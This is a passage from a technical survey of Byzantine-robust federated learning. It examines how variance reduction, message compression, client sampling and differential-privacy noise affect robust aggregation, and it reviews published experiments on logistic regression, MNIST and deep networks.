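The compression noise is now ω‖v_i − h_i‖². If v_i stayed constant, each round would multiply the expected value of ‖v_i − h_i‖² by 1 − 2β + β²(1 + ω). This factor is smallest at β = 1/(1 + ω). For ω = 9 it is then 0.9, so the noise falls to a tenth in 22 rounds. v_i does change in training, but SAGA makes it settle at the client's full gradient as the model converges. The differences v_i − h_i then go to zero, even when clients hold different data and their individual gradients stay nonzero.

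For a strongly convex loss, BROADCAST converges at a geometric rate to a floor of about 8.2(1 + 6ω)C²ζ²/μ², which contains neither σ² nor M². Zhu and Ling conclude that compression comes "for free". However, their theorem requires ωC² ≤ μ²/(56L²). Even in the easiest case, with no attackers and L = μ, this means clients must keep at least 99.6% of their entries.

In logistic regression experiments with 50 honest and 20 Byzantine clients, compression kept 10% of each message. BROADCAST resisted all three attacks as well as Byrd-SAGA did without compression, while SGD and SAGA with directly compressed messages had large errors under two of them. BROADCAST therefore worked in these experiments under far heavier compression than the theorem covers.

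### Recursive estimators with compression

Byz-VR-MARINA removes this restriction. In an ordinary round, an honest client compresses only its latest gradient difference, whose length is at most proportional to the length s of the model's last step. The compression noise is then of order ωs², which the proof can offset in the same way as the sampling noise of a recursive estimator. The loss need not be convex, and ω can be any size, although a larger ω requires smaller steps.

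In full-gradient rounds, however, clients send uncompressed vectors. To keep the average message short, Gorbunov and colleagues limit the probability p of such a round to 1/(1 + ω). With 10% sparsification, one full vector every ten rounds uses about as much bandwidth as all the compressed messages in between. Lowering p also raises the proven error floor, which is of order κζ²/p.

Byz-DASHA-PAGE, by Rammal and colleagues, avoids uncompressed rounds. Each client has a PAGE estimate h_i of its gradient and a second vector g_i, of which the server holds a copy. When the estimate changes from h_i to h_i′, the client sends

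$$Q\big(h_i'-h_i-a\,(g_i-h_i)\big),$$

and both sides add this message to g_i. On average, the gap between g_i and the estimate shrinks by a factor of 1 − a per round, so old compression errors fade. Clients still compute full gradients occasionally, but they send them in compressed form. The number of rounds is of order

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(1+\Big(\omega+\frac{\sqrt m}{b}\Big)\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac1G}+\sqrt\kappa\Big)\right).$$

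Compression and sampling noise add up here, whereas they multiply each other in the bound for Byz-VR-MARINA.

Whether compression saves bandwidth depends on the constants. The table uses the constants from Rammal and colleagues' theorem, assuming 100 honest clients with identical data, 1,000 samples, batches of 32 and smoothness constants of 1. It lists the number of rounds in units of 2Δ/ε².

| | No attackers (κ = 0) | κ = 0.1 |
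|---|---|---|
| Rounds with full vectors | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Rounds with 10% of the entries | 4.8 | 28.7 |
| Total entries sent, relative to full vectors | 42% | 143% |

Without attackers, compression more than halves the traffic, because the compression errors of 100 honest clients largely cancel in the mean. Under attack they may not cancel, and the theorem's worst-case bound then guarantees no saving. In experiments on the phishing dataset, Rammal and colleagues found that Byz-DASHA-PAGE converged faster per transmitted bit than Byz-VR-MARINA, but both methods used compression, so the result doesn't show whether compression itself saves traffic.

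### Error feedback

Practitioners often prefer top-k compression, which sends the k largest entries of a vector without rescaling them. Its squared error is at most (1 − α)‖v‖², where α = k/d. When clients send 10% of the entries, this bound is 0.9‖v‖², compared with 9‖v‖² for random sparsification. But top-k compression is biased, because a client may omit the same small entries in every round. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) notes that this bias can accumulate and that many early remedies relied on restrictive assumptions, such as bounded gradients.

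Error feedback corrects the bias by sending omitted entries later. In a version called EF21, the client and the server both store a vector g_i. The client sends the k largest entries, by absolute value, of the difference between its current gradient and g_i, and both sides add them to g_i. Suppose the gradient stays at (5, 3, 2), g_i starts at zero and k = 1. The client sends the 5 first, then the 3, then the 2, and after three rounds g_i equals the gradient.

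Rammal and colleagues' Byz-EF21 combines EF21 with robust aggregation and needs on the order of (1 + √κ)/(αε²) rounds. Its proven floor is (4κ + 2√κ)ζ². For small κ, the second term makes this floor much larger than the usual order κζ². A variant, Byz-EF21-BC, also compresses the model updates that the server broadcasts. The compression parameters of the two directions multiply in its bound, so top-k compression at 10% both ways increases the bound on rounds by a factor of 100.

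Both methods compute full gradients in every round. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Learning via Compressed Momentum Filtering*, removed this requirement with Byz-EF21-SGDM, in which clients compress the change in their worker momentum. The method works with any batch size, its floor is again of order κζ², and to leading order it needs

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^4}\Big(\kappa+\frac1G\Big)$$

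rounds. The compression parameter α does not appear, so at high accuracy compression hardly increases the number of rounds. A likely reason is that high accuracy requires a small η. Each new gradient then changes the momentum only slightly, which leaves little to compress. The price is the slower 1/ε⁴ rate of momentum methods. Byz-DM21 and Byz-VR-DM21 build on this method.

Compression also limits what attackers can send because, as Liu and colleagues point out, the server can exclude a client that sends a dense vector. This restriction is weak, since an attacker can still give its k entries any values. The server adds those entries to a stored vector, so the attacker can replace the whole vector within d/k rounds.

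### Rounds with a Byzantine majority

Large federations may have millions of clients, and the server samples only a few in each round. Suppose it draws 5 clients at random from 100, of which 20 are Byzantine. The probability of drawing at least three Byzantine clients is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{3}\binom{80}{2}+\binom{20}{4}\binom{80}{1}+\binom{20}{5}}{\binom{100}{5}}=\frac{4{,}005{,}504}{75{,}287{,}520}\approx 5.3\%.$$

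Attackers therefore have a majority in about one round out of 19, and the chance of at least one such round in 100 is 99.6%. A single such round can ruin the model, because no aggregator can resist a majority that sends arbitrarily long vectors. With 21 clients per round, a Byzantine majority occurs only once in about 6,600 rounds, but a run of 10,000 rounds still has a 78% chance of including one. A Byzantine majority is impossible only when each round samples at least 40 clients.

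Earlier work on partial participation required samples large enough to prevent a Byzantine majority. Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, instead limited the damage that a majority can do. Their method, Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, follows Byz-VR-MARINA, with two changes in ordinary rounds. The server contacts only a small sample of clients, and it shortens any gradient difference longer than

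$$\lambda_{t+1}=\alpha_{t+1}\,\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|$$

to that length. Here α is a clipping coefficient chosen by the server, not the compression parameter. The server then aggregates the clipped differences and adds the result to the previous aggregate F_t.

Byz-VR-MARINA suits client sampling because honest clients build on the shared vector F_t, so a newly sampled client needs no stored vector of its own. Byz-DASHA-PAGE and the error-feedback methods need an up-to-date vector from every client.

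### Why the clipping is harmless to honest clients

Suppose the loss on every sample is L-smooth and the model has just moved a distance s. An honest client's gradient difference then has length at most Ls, whichever samples it draws. If clients do not compress their messages and the clipping threshold λ equals Ls, clipping never changes an honest client's message.

For most aggregators, the output is no longer than the longest input, so the aggregate of the clipped differences has length at most Ls even if every sampled client is Byzantine. The true gradient also changes by at most Ls, so the round adds at most 2Ls to the error of F_t. Because this bound is proportional to the step length, the convergence proof can offset the added error in the same way as for Byz-VR-MARINA.

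Recursive variance reduction makes honest messages shrink as the steps get smaller, so the clipping limit can shrink too. Plain stochastic gradients still have a typical length of about σ near a minimum, so a limit low enough to make attackers harmless would also clip honest messages.

Random sparsification complicates clipping because it can make a gradient difference up to d/k times longer. Malinovsky and colleagues prove one theorem with a clipping limit of (d/k)Ls, which leaves all honest messages unclipped but lets attackers send larger ones. Another theorem uses a limit of 2Ls, which clips some honest messages. The better choice depends on how often attackers have a majority.

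### What the guarantee needs

In each round, with probability p, a larger group of clients must compute full gradients, which the server does not clip. The group must be large enough to keep its Byzantine share below a known limit that the aggregator can handle. If that limit is 40%, at least 50 of the 100 clients in the example must take part. With p = 0.05, an average of about seven clients then take part per round.

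The server must also know an upper bound on the number of Byzantine clients and choose a clipping coefficient, which in the theorem depends on L. It must sample clients uniformly at random, and the loss on each sample must be smooth. When clients hold different data, an error floor remains. Malinovsky and colleagues also describe a version that replaces the full gradients with large batches, but this adds sampling noise back to the error floor.

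The step size is at most 1/(L(1 + √A)), where the constant A has separate terms for rounds with and without too many attackers. When the server samples 5 of 100 clients, without compression, and the aggregator tolerates two Byzantine clients among the five, rounds with an attacker majority contribute about 1.3/p² to A. The other rounds contribute at least 166/p², even with the lowest κ possible for two Byzantine clients in five. So aggregating five messages, two of which may be Byzantine, weakens the guarantee far more than the rounds with an attacker majority do.

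This helps explain why a simpler variant can do better when few clients are sampled. In ordinary rounds, the server averages the clipped differences, and it uses a robust aggregator only when the larger group takes part. All five sampled clients are honest in 32% of rounds, and the average then has no bias from robust aggregation. If all clients take part in the full-gradient rounds, the variant's floor also no longer includes the factor 1/p.

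Malinovsky and colleagues tested the original method with 15 honest and 5 Byzantine clients, all with the same data, and sampled four per round. The attackers followed the protocol until they had a majority of the sampled clients, then pushed the model back towards its starting point. Without clipping, training made no lasting progress. With clipping, it converged at a geometric rate for clipping limits that differed by a factor of 1,000, although a poorly chosen limit slowed convergence.

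For neural networks, they applied the same clipping to worker momentum, because they consider standard variance reduction ineffective there. This also protected against this attack, but they have no proof that covers clipped momentum. At a fixed η, the fresh sampling noise in a momentum message does not shrink as the model's steps get smaller, so the argument above does not carry over directly.

### Noise that protects privacy

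A client's messages can reveal information about its data. Differential privacy limits this risk with random noise. A randomised procedure A is (ε_p, δ_p)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set O of outputs,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon_p}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\delta_p.$$

In client-level privacy, neighbouring datasets differ by all of one client's data. A small ε_p means an observer can hardly tell whether that client took part.

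Zhang and Hu (2023), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Variance Reduction and Differential Privacy*, study a common mechanism. Each client clips its update to length τ and adds Gaussian noise with variance ν²τ² to every entry. For one local step and a plain mean v̄ over all n clients, they bound the error by

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar v-\nabla f(x)\|^2\le\frac4G\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\mathbb{E}\,\|g_i-\nabla f_i(x)\|^2+\frac2B\sum_{j\ \text{Byzantine}}\mathbb{E}\,\|b_j\|^2+\frac{d\,\tau^2\nu^2}{n}+4M^2.$$

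Here B is the number of Byzantine clients, b_j is the vector from Byzantine client j, and M² bounds the squared length of the clients' full gradients. The last term makes the bound too loose to prove convergence, but the bound separates the sources of error. Variance reduction lowers the first term, which is at most 4σ², and clipping limits the second.

The privacy guarantee fixes the noise multiplier ν in the third term. If the server samples a share q of the clients in each of T rounds, a sufficient condition is

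$$\nu^2\ \ge\ \frac{7q^2T\,(\varepsilon_p+2\log(1/\delta_p))}{\varepsilon_p^2}.$$

The variance of the privacy noise required in each round is proportional to the total number of rounds. Methods that suppress sampling noise by taking small steps over many rounds therefore need more privacy noise in every round.

A client can change the number of noisy entries and the clipping length. In FedVRDP, Zhang and Hu's method, the server selects the k largest parameters of the current model, and all clients send only those entries. This reduces d to k in the third term. It also shortens the updates, which allows a smaller τ. The server makes the selection because a client's own choice of entries could reveal something about its data. Unlike random sparsification, this compression does not push honest messages apart, because every client uses the same entries.

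Clients send 30% of the roughly 1.6 million parameters in Zhang and Hu's image classifier, and they clip their updates to a maximum length of τ = 0.5. With ν = 0.14, which Zhang and Hu used in one comparison, the noise in a client's message has a typical length of 48, almost 100 times that maximum. Averaging 100 messages reduces the noise to about 4.8, but a robust aggregator does not benefit from this in the worst case, because its error bound is κ times the spread of the individual messages. Measured as a squared length, the noise contributes about 2,350 to that spread and the clipped updates at most 0.25, so even perfect variance reduction would improve the bound by only about 0.01%.

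The server in FedVRDP receives only the sum of the clients' messages, through a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation that hides individual vectors. It cannot compute a median or compare clients, and it does not use a robust aggregator. The method relies on clipping to limit the attackers' influence, and Zhang and Hu assume that a separate check forces Byzantine clients to follow the privacy mechanism.

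On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, with 20% Byzantine clients, FedVRDP reached 75% and 77% accuracy under two attacks designed to push the model against the honest direction. Bulyan, a robust aggregation rule without privacy, reached 63% and 62%. Variance reduction cannot explain this gain, because each client held ten samples and used batches of ten, so its gradients had no sampling noise. On the Shakespeare text dataset, where batches were smaller than the local datasets, FedVRDP led Bulyan by about four percentage points under one attack and tied with it under the other.

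Privacy noise can also hinder attackers. Zhang and Hu compared federated averaging with and without the noise, using the same clipping. The noise reduced accuracy when attackers were few but improved it when between 10% and 25% of clients were Byzantine. Bulyan still did better than both versions.

### Several local steps between rounds

In federated averaging, a client takes H local steps and sends the total change in its model. If the model hardly moves during these steps, the change is proportional to the average of H stochastic gradients, which has a variance of about σ²/H, so local steps reduce sampling noise as a larger batch would.

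Momentum is less useful when each client participates rarely. In the Fashion-MNIST experiment, the server samples 100 of 6,000 clients per round, so a client participates once every 60 rounds on average, and its old momentum is out of date by the time it returns. Zhang and Hu therefore reset momentum to zero at the start of every round. But the restarted average then contains only the H gradients of the current round, and it weights them unevenly. For H = 13 and η = 0.1, roughly the Shakespeare settings, the total update has the same relative noise as about 11 equally weighted gradients, which is slightly worse than plain local steps, which weight all 13 equally.

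Longer local training also moves each client's model towards that client's own minimum. For example, two honest clients with losses x²/2 and 3(x − 1)²/2 have a joint minimum at 0.75. If both train to convergence in every round, they return models at 0 and 1, which the server averages to 0.5. This error occurs even without attackers or sampling noise, and taking fewer or smaller local steps reduces it.

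The convergence theorems for BROADCAST, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, Byz-EF21-SGDM and Byz-VR-MARINA-PP cover only a single model update per round, as does Zhang and Hu's error decomposition. Zhang and Hu's experiments with local momentum therefore go beyond their analysis.

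## What do experiments on convex problems and small networks show?

The constants in the convergence theorems are too loose to predict how much variance reduction helps in practice, so the benefit has to be measured in experiments. Most early experiments use logistic regression with a penalty on the parameters, for which researchers can compute the best model, x*, and measure the optimality gap, f(x) − f(x*), at every round.

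### Byrd-SAGA on logistic regression

In 2019, Wu and colleagues tested Byrd-SAGA with 50 honest and 20 Byzantine clients on two public datasets. IJCNN1 has 49,990 training samples, or about 1,000 per honest client, with 22 features each. COVTYPE, which describes forest plots, has 581,012 samples, or about 11,600 per honest client, with 54 features each.

They compared SGD on single samples, SGD on batches of 50 and SAGA, each with the plain mean and with the geometric median. For each method, they chose the step size that gave the smallest optimality gap without attackers, and kept it when they added the attacks. Besides the Gaussian and sign-flipping attacks, they used a zero-gradient attack, in which the Byzantine messages cancel the sum of the honest ones.

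With the plain mean, all three methods failed under attack. With the geometric median, the results on IJCNN1 followed the noise level:

| Method | New gradients per client and round | Step size | Order of honest-message variance | Optimality gap under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD, single samples | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Largest |
| SGD, batches of 50 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Middle |
| SAGA | 1 | 0.02 | 0.001 | Smallest |

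Comparing the first and last rows largely isolates the effect of the correction from SAGA's table. Both methods use the same step size, aggregator and attacks, and both compute one new gradient per round, apart from SAGA's initial pass over the data. The batch method differs in step size and computation as well as noise.

On COVTYPE, SAGA and the batches of 50 had similar optimality gaps and honest-message variances of the same order. This supports the view that the variance determines the gap, since the two methods reduce noise in different ways. SAGA still converged faster because it could take steps twice as long. Its advantage in variance was smaller than on IJCNN1, possibly because the local datasets are larger. A client that draws one sample per round refreshes a given table entry about once in 11,600 rounds on COVTYPE, compared with once in 1,000 on IJCNN1.

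Wu and colleagues also combined SAGA with other aggregators. The plain mean performed best without attackers, the geometric median under the Gaussian attack, and Krum under the other two attacks.

### Which of these attacks exploit noise

A test of variance reduction is informative only if noise helps the attacker. The zero-gradient and sign-flipping attacks are nearly the same in this respect. With 50 honest and 20 Byzantine clients, each zero-gradient attacker sends −50/20 = −2.5 times the honest mean, and each sign-flipping attacker sends −3 times.

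The definition of the geometric median explains why noise helps both. It is the point at which pulls of equal strength towards all 70 vectors cancel. At the zero vector, the 20 identical Byzantine vectors pull with a combined strength of 20 against the honest mean. The honest vectors pull the other way, but noise points them in different directions, so their pulls partly cancel. If all clients hold the same data and the noise is spread evenly over many coordinates, the combined honest pull is about

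$$50\,\sqrt{\frac{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\sigma^2/50}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2+\sigma^2}}.$$

This drops below 20 once the true gradient is shorter than about 0.41σ. The geometric median then points against the honest mean, and the update tends to raise the loss. For noise variances of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, the reversal begins at gradient lengths of about 0.13, 0.04 and 0.013. The geometric-median lemma stops guaranteeing progress at lengths about eight times greater, so on this estimate its bound is loose for these attacks.

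The Gaussian attack benefits much less from honest clients' noise. Its 20 vectors point in random directions, so their sum is only about √20, or 4.5, times as long as one of them, and its direction changes every round. Success against this attack is therefore weak evidence for variance reduction.

### When every client holds the same data

Wu and colleagues tested the mechanism most directly by giving every honest client the whole IJCNN1 dataset, which removes heterogeneity but leaves the sampling noise of a single gradient nearly unchanged. Byrd-SAGA's error vanished, as its theorem predicts, while SGD with single samples and with batches of 50 settled at the same errors as before.

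The step sizes were 50 times smaller than in the first experiment, at 0.0004 for SGD and SAGA and 0.0002 for SGD with batches. Without attackers, smaller steps would make SGD's final error much smaller, because more of the noise would average out. Here the errors of both SGD methods stayed the same, which fits the earlier argument that a constant bias keeps the model at the same wrong point whatever the step size.

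The change in step size makes SAGA's result harder to compare with the first experiment. If Wu and colleagues had split the data at random there, ζ² would have been roughly a thousandth of σ², or of order 0.0001. SAGA's messages had a variance of order 0.001, so much of it may have been sampling noise that smaller steps would also have reduced. But in the second experiment, SAGA and single-sample SGD used the same step size, so the difference between them comes from the correction.

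### A small network on MNIST

Wu and colleagues then trained a network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons on the 60,000 MNIST training images, running each method for 15,000 rounds. The table gives the final accuracy with the geometric median.

| Attack | SGD, single samples | SGD, batches of 50 | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 98.0% | 96.3% |
| Gaussian | 92.5% | 98.0% | 96.4% |
| Sign-flipping | 0.03% | 90.3% | 86.4% |
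| Zero-gradient | 26.2% | 81.5% | 92.4% |

An accuracy of 0.03% is far worse than guessing, which would give about 10%. The updates must have increased the loss until the model almost never predicted the correct digit. With the plain mean, sign-flipping had the same effect on all three methods. The mean of 50 honest vectors and 20 copies of −3 times their average is −1/7 of the honest mean, so every update raises the loss. Under the zero-gradient attack, the plain mean is zero and the model stays untrained, with an accuracy of just under 10%.

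Noise also reduced accuracy when there was no attacker. Replacing the plain mean with the geometric median lowered the accuracy of single-sample SGD from 97.0% to 92.3%, but lowered that of SAGA only from 96.5% to 96.3%. This fits the earlier examples in which the median differs from the mean of noisy gradients even when all clients are honest.

Batches of 50 beat SAGA in three of the four settings, but required far more computation. Each client computed 750,000 gradients with batches, or 625 passes over its 1,200 images. SAGA computed about 16,200, including those that fill the table. The batch method also used a step size of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for the other two. Batches would be a reasonable choice for a federation in which communication is limited and computation is plentiful. The experiment does not show which method is better for the same number of gradients, or how SAGA would perform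 with batches of 50.

The ranking under attack is also fragile. Batches led SAGA by four points under sign-flipping and trailed it by eleven under the zero-gradient attack, although the Byzantine vectors in the two attacks differ only in length, by 20%. Wu and colleagues report one accuracy per setting, with no spread over repeated runs. The gap between single-sample SGD and the other two methods is too large for the missing spread to matter, but the order of batches and SAGA is uncertain.

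### Later methods on identical data

Fedin and Gorbunov tested BR-LSVRG in 2023 with 13 honest and 3 Byzantine clients, all with access to the full dataset. They used logistic regression on four datasets (a9a, phishing, w8a and mushrooms) with between 8,124 and 49,749 samples each. The attacks were label-flipping, bit-flipping (each attacker reverses the sign of its own gradient), ALIE with a shift of 1.06 standard deviations, and inner-product manipulation (IPM), in which attackers send −0.1 times the honest mean.

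One experiment compared single samples with batches of 1% of the dataset at the same step size. BR-LSVRG reached very high accuracy in every run with batches, and even with single samples its optimality gap always fell to 10⁻⁵ or less.

A second experiment compared BR-LSVRG with Byz-VR-MARINA and Byrd-SAGA, using the same batch size and a step size of 5/(2L) for all three. BR-LSVRG and Byz-VR-MARINA reached very high accuracy at a similar speed. Byrd-SAGA reached lower accuracy in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and smaller step sizes did not improve it.

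Gorbunov and colleagues found a similar difference with four honest clients and one Byzantine client, each holding the full a9a dataset. To save memory, they replaced SAGA in Byrd-SAGA with SVRG and called the result Byrd-SVRG. On logistic regression with a non-convex penalty, Byrd-SVRG stalled short of the solution, both without an attack and under ALIE, while Byz-VR-MARINA reached it.

These findings conflict with the vanishing error that Wu and colleagues measured for Byrd-SAGA on identical data. Step size may be part of the reason, since smaller steps keep the stored gradients of SAGA and SVRG more accurate. Wu and colleagues used a step size of 0.0004, whereas the smallest that Gorbunov and colleagues tried was 0.005. But the problems and batch sizes also differed, and Fedin and Gorbunov tried smaller steps without success, which is evidence against this explanation. Neither comparison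 isolates the effect of the gradient estimator, because Byrd-SAGA uses the geometric median alone, while the newer methods require an aggregator with a stronger guarantee.

The main test of Byz-VR-MARINA used the same five clients and ordinary logistic regression. The server applied bucketing in pairs, then the coordinate-wise median. Gorbunov and colleagues compared the method with SGD and worker momentum, with no attack and under label-flipping, bit-flipping, ALIE and IPM attacks. Every method used batches of 32 and the best of three step sizes, and the results are averages over three runs. Only Byz-VR-MARINA converged at a geometric rate, and the results on w8a were consistent with this.

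ALIE is a suitable attack for these tests because its shift shrinks along with the honest noise. IPM is less informative with so few attackers. For a geometric median with 13 honest and 3 Byzantine clients, the pull calculation gives no reversal at any noise level, because even if noise made all 13 honest vectors perpendicular to one another, their combined pull would be √13, or about 3.6, compared with the attackers' 3. The same is true for four honest clients and one attacker. Bit-flipping also gains little from noise, because each attacker's message contains its own noise, so the Byzantine pulls partly cancel too.

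### Split data and compressed messages

In a second set of tests, Gorbunov and colleagues divided a9a among the honest clients. They report 15 honest and 5 Byzantine clients in the text but 15 clients in total in the captions, so the Byzantine share was either a quarter or a third. They call the data heterogeneous, but they shuffled the samples before dividing them, so the clients' datasets differed only by chance.

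Worker momentum and Byz-VR-MARINA consistently beat plain SGD, but neither was best against every attack. Byz-VR-MARINA did best without an attack and under ALIE and IPM, while momentum did best under label-flipping and bit-flipping. Roughly, Byz-VR-MARINA did better against the attacks that gain more from noise. Gorbunov and colleagues suggest choosing between the two techniques automatically, but leave that to future work. A server cannot simply use the better technique for each attack, because the type of attack is unknown.

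These tests also used settings that bucketing's guarantees don't cover. When 20 clients, 5 of them Byzantine, are paired at random, five of the ten pairs contain an attacker in 52% of rounds. With 15 clients, at least half of the eight groups contain an attacker in 92% of rounds. The aggregator therefore often had no honest majority among its inputs, which makes it harder to attribute the results to the gradient estimators alone.

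With random sparsification to 10% of the entries, Byz-VR-MARINA beat compressed SGD and BR-DIANA (BROADCAST with plain stochastic gradients in place of SAGA) in all settings except bit-flipping. Under bit-flipping, it seemed to need only more training, whereas SGD had stopped improving. Under ALIE with five clients and identical data, compression also reduced the number of bits that Byz-VR-MARINA needed to reach a given optimality gap, which the worst-case theorems do not guarantee.

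Li and colleagues tested heavier attacks in 2026, with 8 Byzantine clients among 20 and data that differed between clients. They again used logistic regression on a9a, but this time applied nearest neighbour mixing before the geometric median or the coordinate-wise median. The attacks were sign-flipping, label-flipping, ALIE and IPM.

Byz-VR-DM21 kept the variance of the honest messages low throughout, even after convergence. Byz-DM21, which uses double momentum without the variance-reducing correction, had a variance comparable to that of Byz-VR-MARINA. Both double-momentum methods converged quickly and reached a lower training loss than the others. Byz-VR-MARINA could also converge quickly, but its loss fluctuated strongly under attack.

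The comparison with Byz-VR-MARINA mixes sampling noise with compression noise. The double-momentum methods used top-k compression, while Byz-VR-MARINA used random sparsification because its theory requires an unbiased compressor. Random sparsification adds far more noise than top-k, so the measured variances do not show how much sampling noise each estimator removed.

Byz-DM21 and Byz-VR-DM21 make a better comparison because they use the same compressor and differ in the variance-reducing correction. Byz-VR-DM21, which includes the correction, converged faster. Li and colleagues attribute this to variance reduction, although the correction also doubles the number of gradients computed from each batch.

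### Computation and the measure of success

Few of these experiments changed only the noise. The table lists the comparisons that come closest to doing so. For methods that sometimes compute full gradients, the numbers are based on the assumption that this happens with probability b/m, the value recommended in their theory.

| Comparison | Byzantine clients | Average gradients per client and round | Other differences |
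|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues: single-sample SGD and SAGA | 20 of 70 | 1 and 1 | None in step size or aggregator |
| Wu and colleagues: batches of 50 and SAGA | 20 of 70 | 50 and 1 | Step size |
| Fedin and Gorbunov: BR-LSVRG with small and large batches | 3 of 16 | 3 and 240–1,500 | How often clients update the reference model |
| Gorbunov and colleagues: SGD and Byz-VR-MARINA | 1 of 5 | 32 and 96 | Step size tuned for each method |
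| Li and colleagues: Byz-DM21 and Byz-VR-DM21 | 8 of 20 | b and 2b | None in compressor or aggregator |

The extra computation cannot explain Byz-VR-MARINA's geometric convergence, because once SGD has reached its error floor, tripling the number of rounds would not help. The extra computation matters more when comparing speed. For example, if Byz-VR-DM21 needed 40% fewer rounds than Byz-DM21, it would still compute 20% more gradients.

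All the logistic regression results are training losses or optimality gaps, which show whether an error floor exists but not whether the model predicts better. Wu and colleagues report accuracy for the MNIST experiment but do not specify whether they measured it on training or test images.

Very small optimality gaps have little practical value on these datasets. For a correctly specified logistic model without a penalty, the expected excess loss on new data is roughly the number of parameters divided by twice the number of training samples, even if training finds the exact minimum. For the four datasets of Fedin and Gorbunov, this is between 0.002 and 0.007. BR-LSVRG with single samples came within 10⁻⁵ of the minimum, about 1/200 of the smallest of these values, so the smaller gaps achieved with larger batches would hardly change its predictions on new data.

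## Does the benefit carry over to deep networks?

SVRG and similar methods work well on logistic regression, where the loss is smooth and each sample's gradient changes slowly as the model changes. In deep networks they have brought little improvement, even without attackers. This is a serious objection to using them as a defence, because a correction can make robust aggregation more accurate only if it lowers the noise of honest gradients.

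### How quickly reference gradients go stale

The best-known evidence comes from *On the Ineffectiveness of Variance Reduced Optimization for Deep Learning* by Defazio, one of SAGA's inventors, and Bottou (2018). They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with SVRG, computing one reference gradient per pass over the data, and divided the variance of the corrected gradients by that of plain stochastic gradients.

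A ratio below 1 means the correction reduces noise. A ratio near 2 means the reference gradients have become unrelated to the current ones, so subtracting them adds as much noise again. SVRG also computes about three times as many gradients as SGD, so Defazio and Bottou consider it worthwhile only if the ratio is below one third. The same threshold applies to robustness, because a client could instead use the extra computation to triple its batch size, which would divide the noise by three.

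For LeNet, an older network with about 62,000 parameters, the ratio was between one quarter and one half early in training. For two newer networks, ResNet-110 and a DenseNet, each with over 1.5 million parameters, SVRG increased the variance for most of each pass until epoch 150, when Defazio and Bottou cut the step size tenfold. After 2% of a pass, or about eight updates with batches of 128, the correction removed half of the noise. After 11%, it was adding noise. Computing reference gradients that often would make training about ten times slower.

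To find the cause, Defazio and Bottou compared LeNet with the DenseNet. The gradient changed by about the same amount per unit of distance in both, but the DenseNet moved away from its reference model much faster. Shorter steps should therefore help, and the variance did fall after the cut in step size. But test accuracy on ImageNet photographs did not improve when they switched SVRG on only late in training.

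SVRG reduced test error slightly faster than SGD for LeNet and slightly more slowly for the larger networks. One reason SVRG did not help more is that consecutive steps share the same reference gradient, so their errors are correlated and average out less over time. This correlation matters less for robustness, which depends on how much honest clients' messages differ within a round.

Defazio and Bottou also warn that MNIST, particularly with small networks, is not representative of harder problems. Wu and colleagues used a network with one hidden layer for their MNIST results, so these are weak evidence about larger models.

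Recursive estimators such as MVR should suffer less from stale gradients because their reference is only one update old, but a rough estimate suggests that honest messages may still differ more than with worker momentum. In the two larger networks, the difference between a sample's gradients eight updates apart had a noise variance of about 0.5σ². For a single update, this would be 0.008σ² if the variance grows with the square of the number of updates, or 0.06σ² if it grows in proportion. With η = 0.1, the variance of MVR messages would then settle between 0.09σ² and 0.35σ², compared with 0.053σ² for worker momentum. MVR would still remove the lag, and shorter steps would make the comparison more favourable to it.

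Defazio and Bottou could not get SARAH-style methods to converge reliably on their test problems. They attribute this to errors that accumulate between full gradients.

### Data augmentation and batch normalisation

Two standard training techniques also interfere with the correction. One is data augmentation, which randomly alters each image, for example by cropping or flipping it, each time the network processes it. SVRG needs the gradient of the same sample at two models, but standard software alters the image differently for each gradient, which makes the two gradients less alike.

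Defazio and Bottou solved this by storing each alteration during the reference pass and repeating it later, a method they call transform locking. In a test with LeNet, locking made the variance start at zero after each reference pass and then grow, whereas without locking it was above zero from the start and higher throughout.

Batch normalisation rescales values inside the network using the mean and variance of the current batch. A sample's loss then depends on the other samples in its batch, so the objective is no longer a sum of fixed losses, one per sample. The network also keeps running averages of these statistics for use after training. SVRG evaluates both the current and the reference model, which mixes their statistics in the running averages and makes training diverge. Defazio and Bottou prevented this by restoring the stored statistics after each evaluation of the reference model.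 Their variance measurements include both fixes, so neither problem explains the poor results for the larger networks.

With MVR, a client can avoid part of the difficulty by passing the same batch of augmented images through both the current and previous models. Byz-VR-MARINA has a further problem in its full-gradient rounds: if each client augments its images at random, even clients with identical data send different full gradients, which makes malicious updates somewhat harder to distinguish from honest ones.

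### Weakening the correction

If old gradients are only loosely related to current ones, subtracting a fraction of the correction works better than subtracting all of it. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Coefficient Makes SVRG Effective*, multiply SVRG's correction by a coefficient a:

$$v=\nabla f_j(x)-a\,\big(\nabla f_j(w)-\nabla f(w)\big).$$

The estimate is unbiased for any coefficient a. For each entry of the gradient, the best a is the covariance of the current and reference gradients divided by the variance of the reference gradient. If both gradients have the same variance, the best a equals their correlation r. The full correction (a = 1) then multiplies the noise variance by 2(1 − r), and the best a multiplies it by 1 − r².

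| Correlation r | Noise with the full correction | Noise with the best coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.20σ² | 0.19σ² |
| 0.6 | 0.80σ² | 0.64σ² |
| 0.4 | 1.20σ² | 0.84σ² |
| 0 | 2.00σ² | 1.00σ² |

Yin and colleagues computed the best coefficients for small networks on CIFAR-10. The average coefficient stayed near 1 for logistic regression but fell to about 0.6 for a two-layer network and 0.4 for a four-layer one. If the variances were equal, a coefficient of 0.4 would remove only 16% of the noise and lower the bound on an aggregator's error, measured as a distance, by 8%. Tripling the batch size would lower that bound by 42%.

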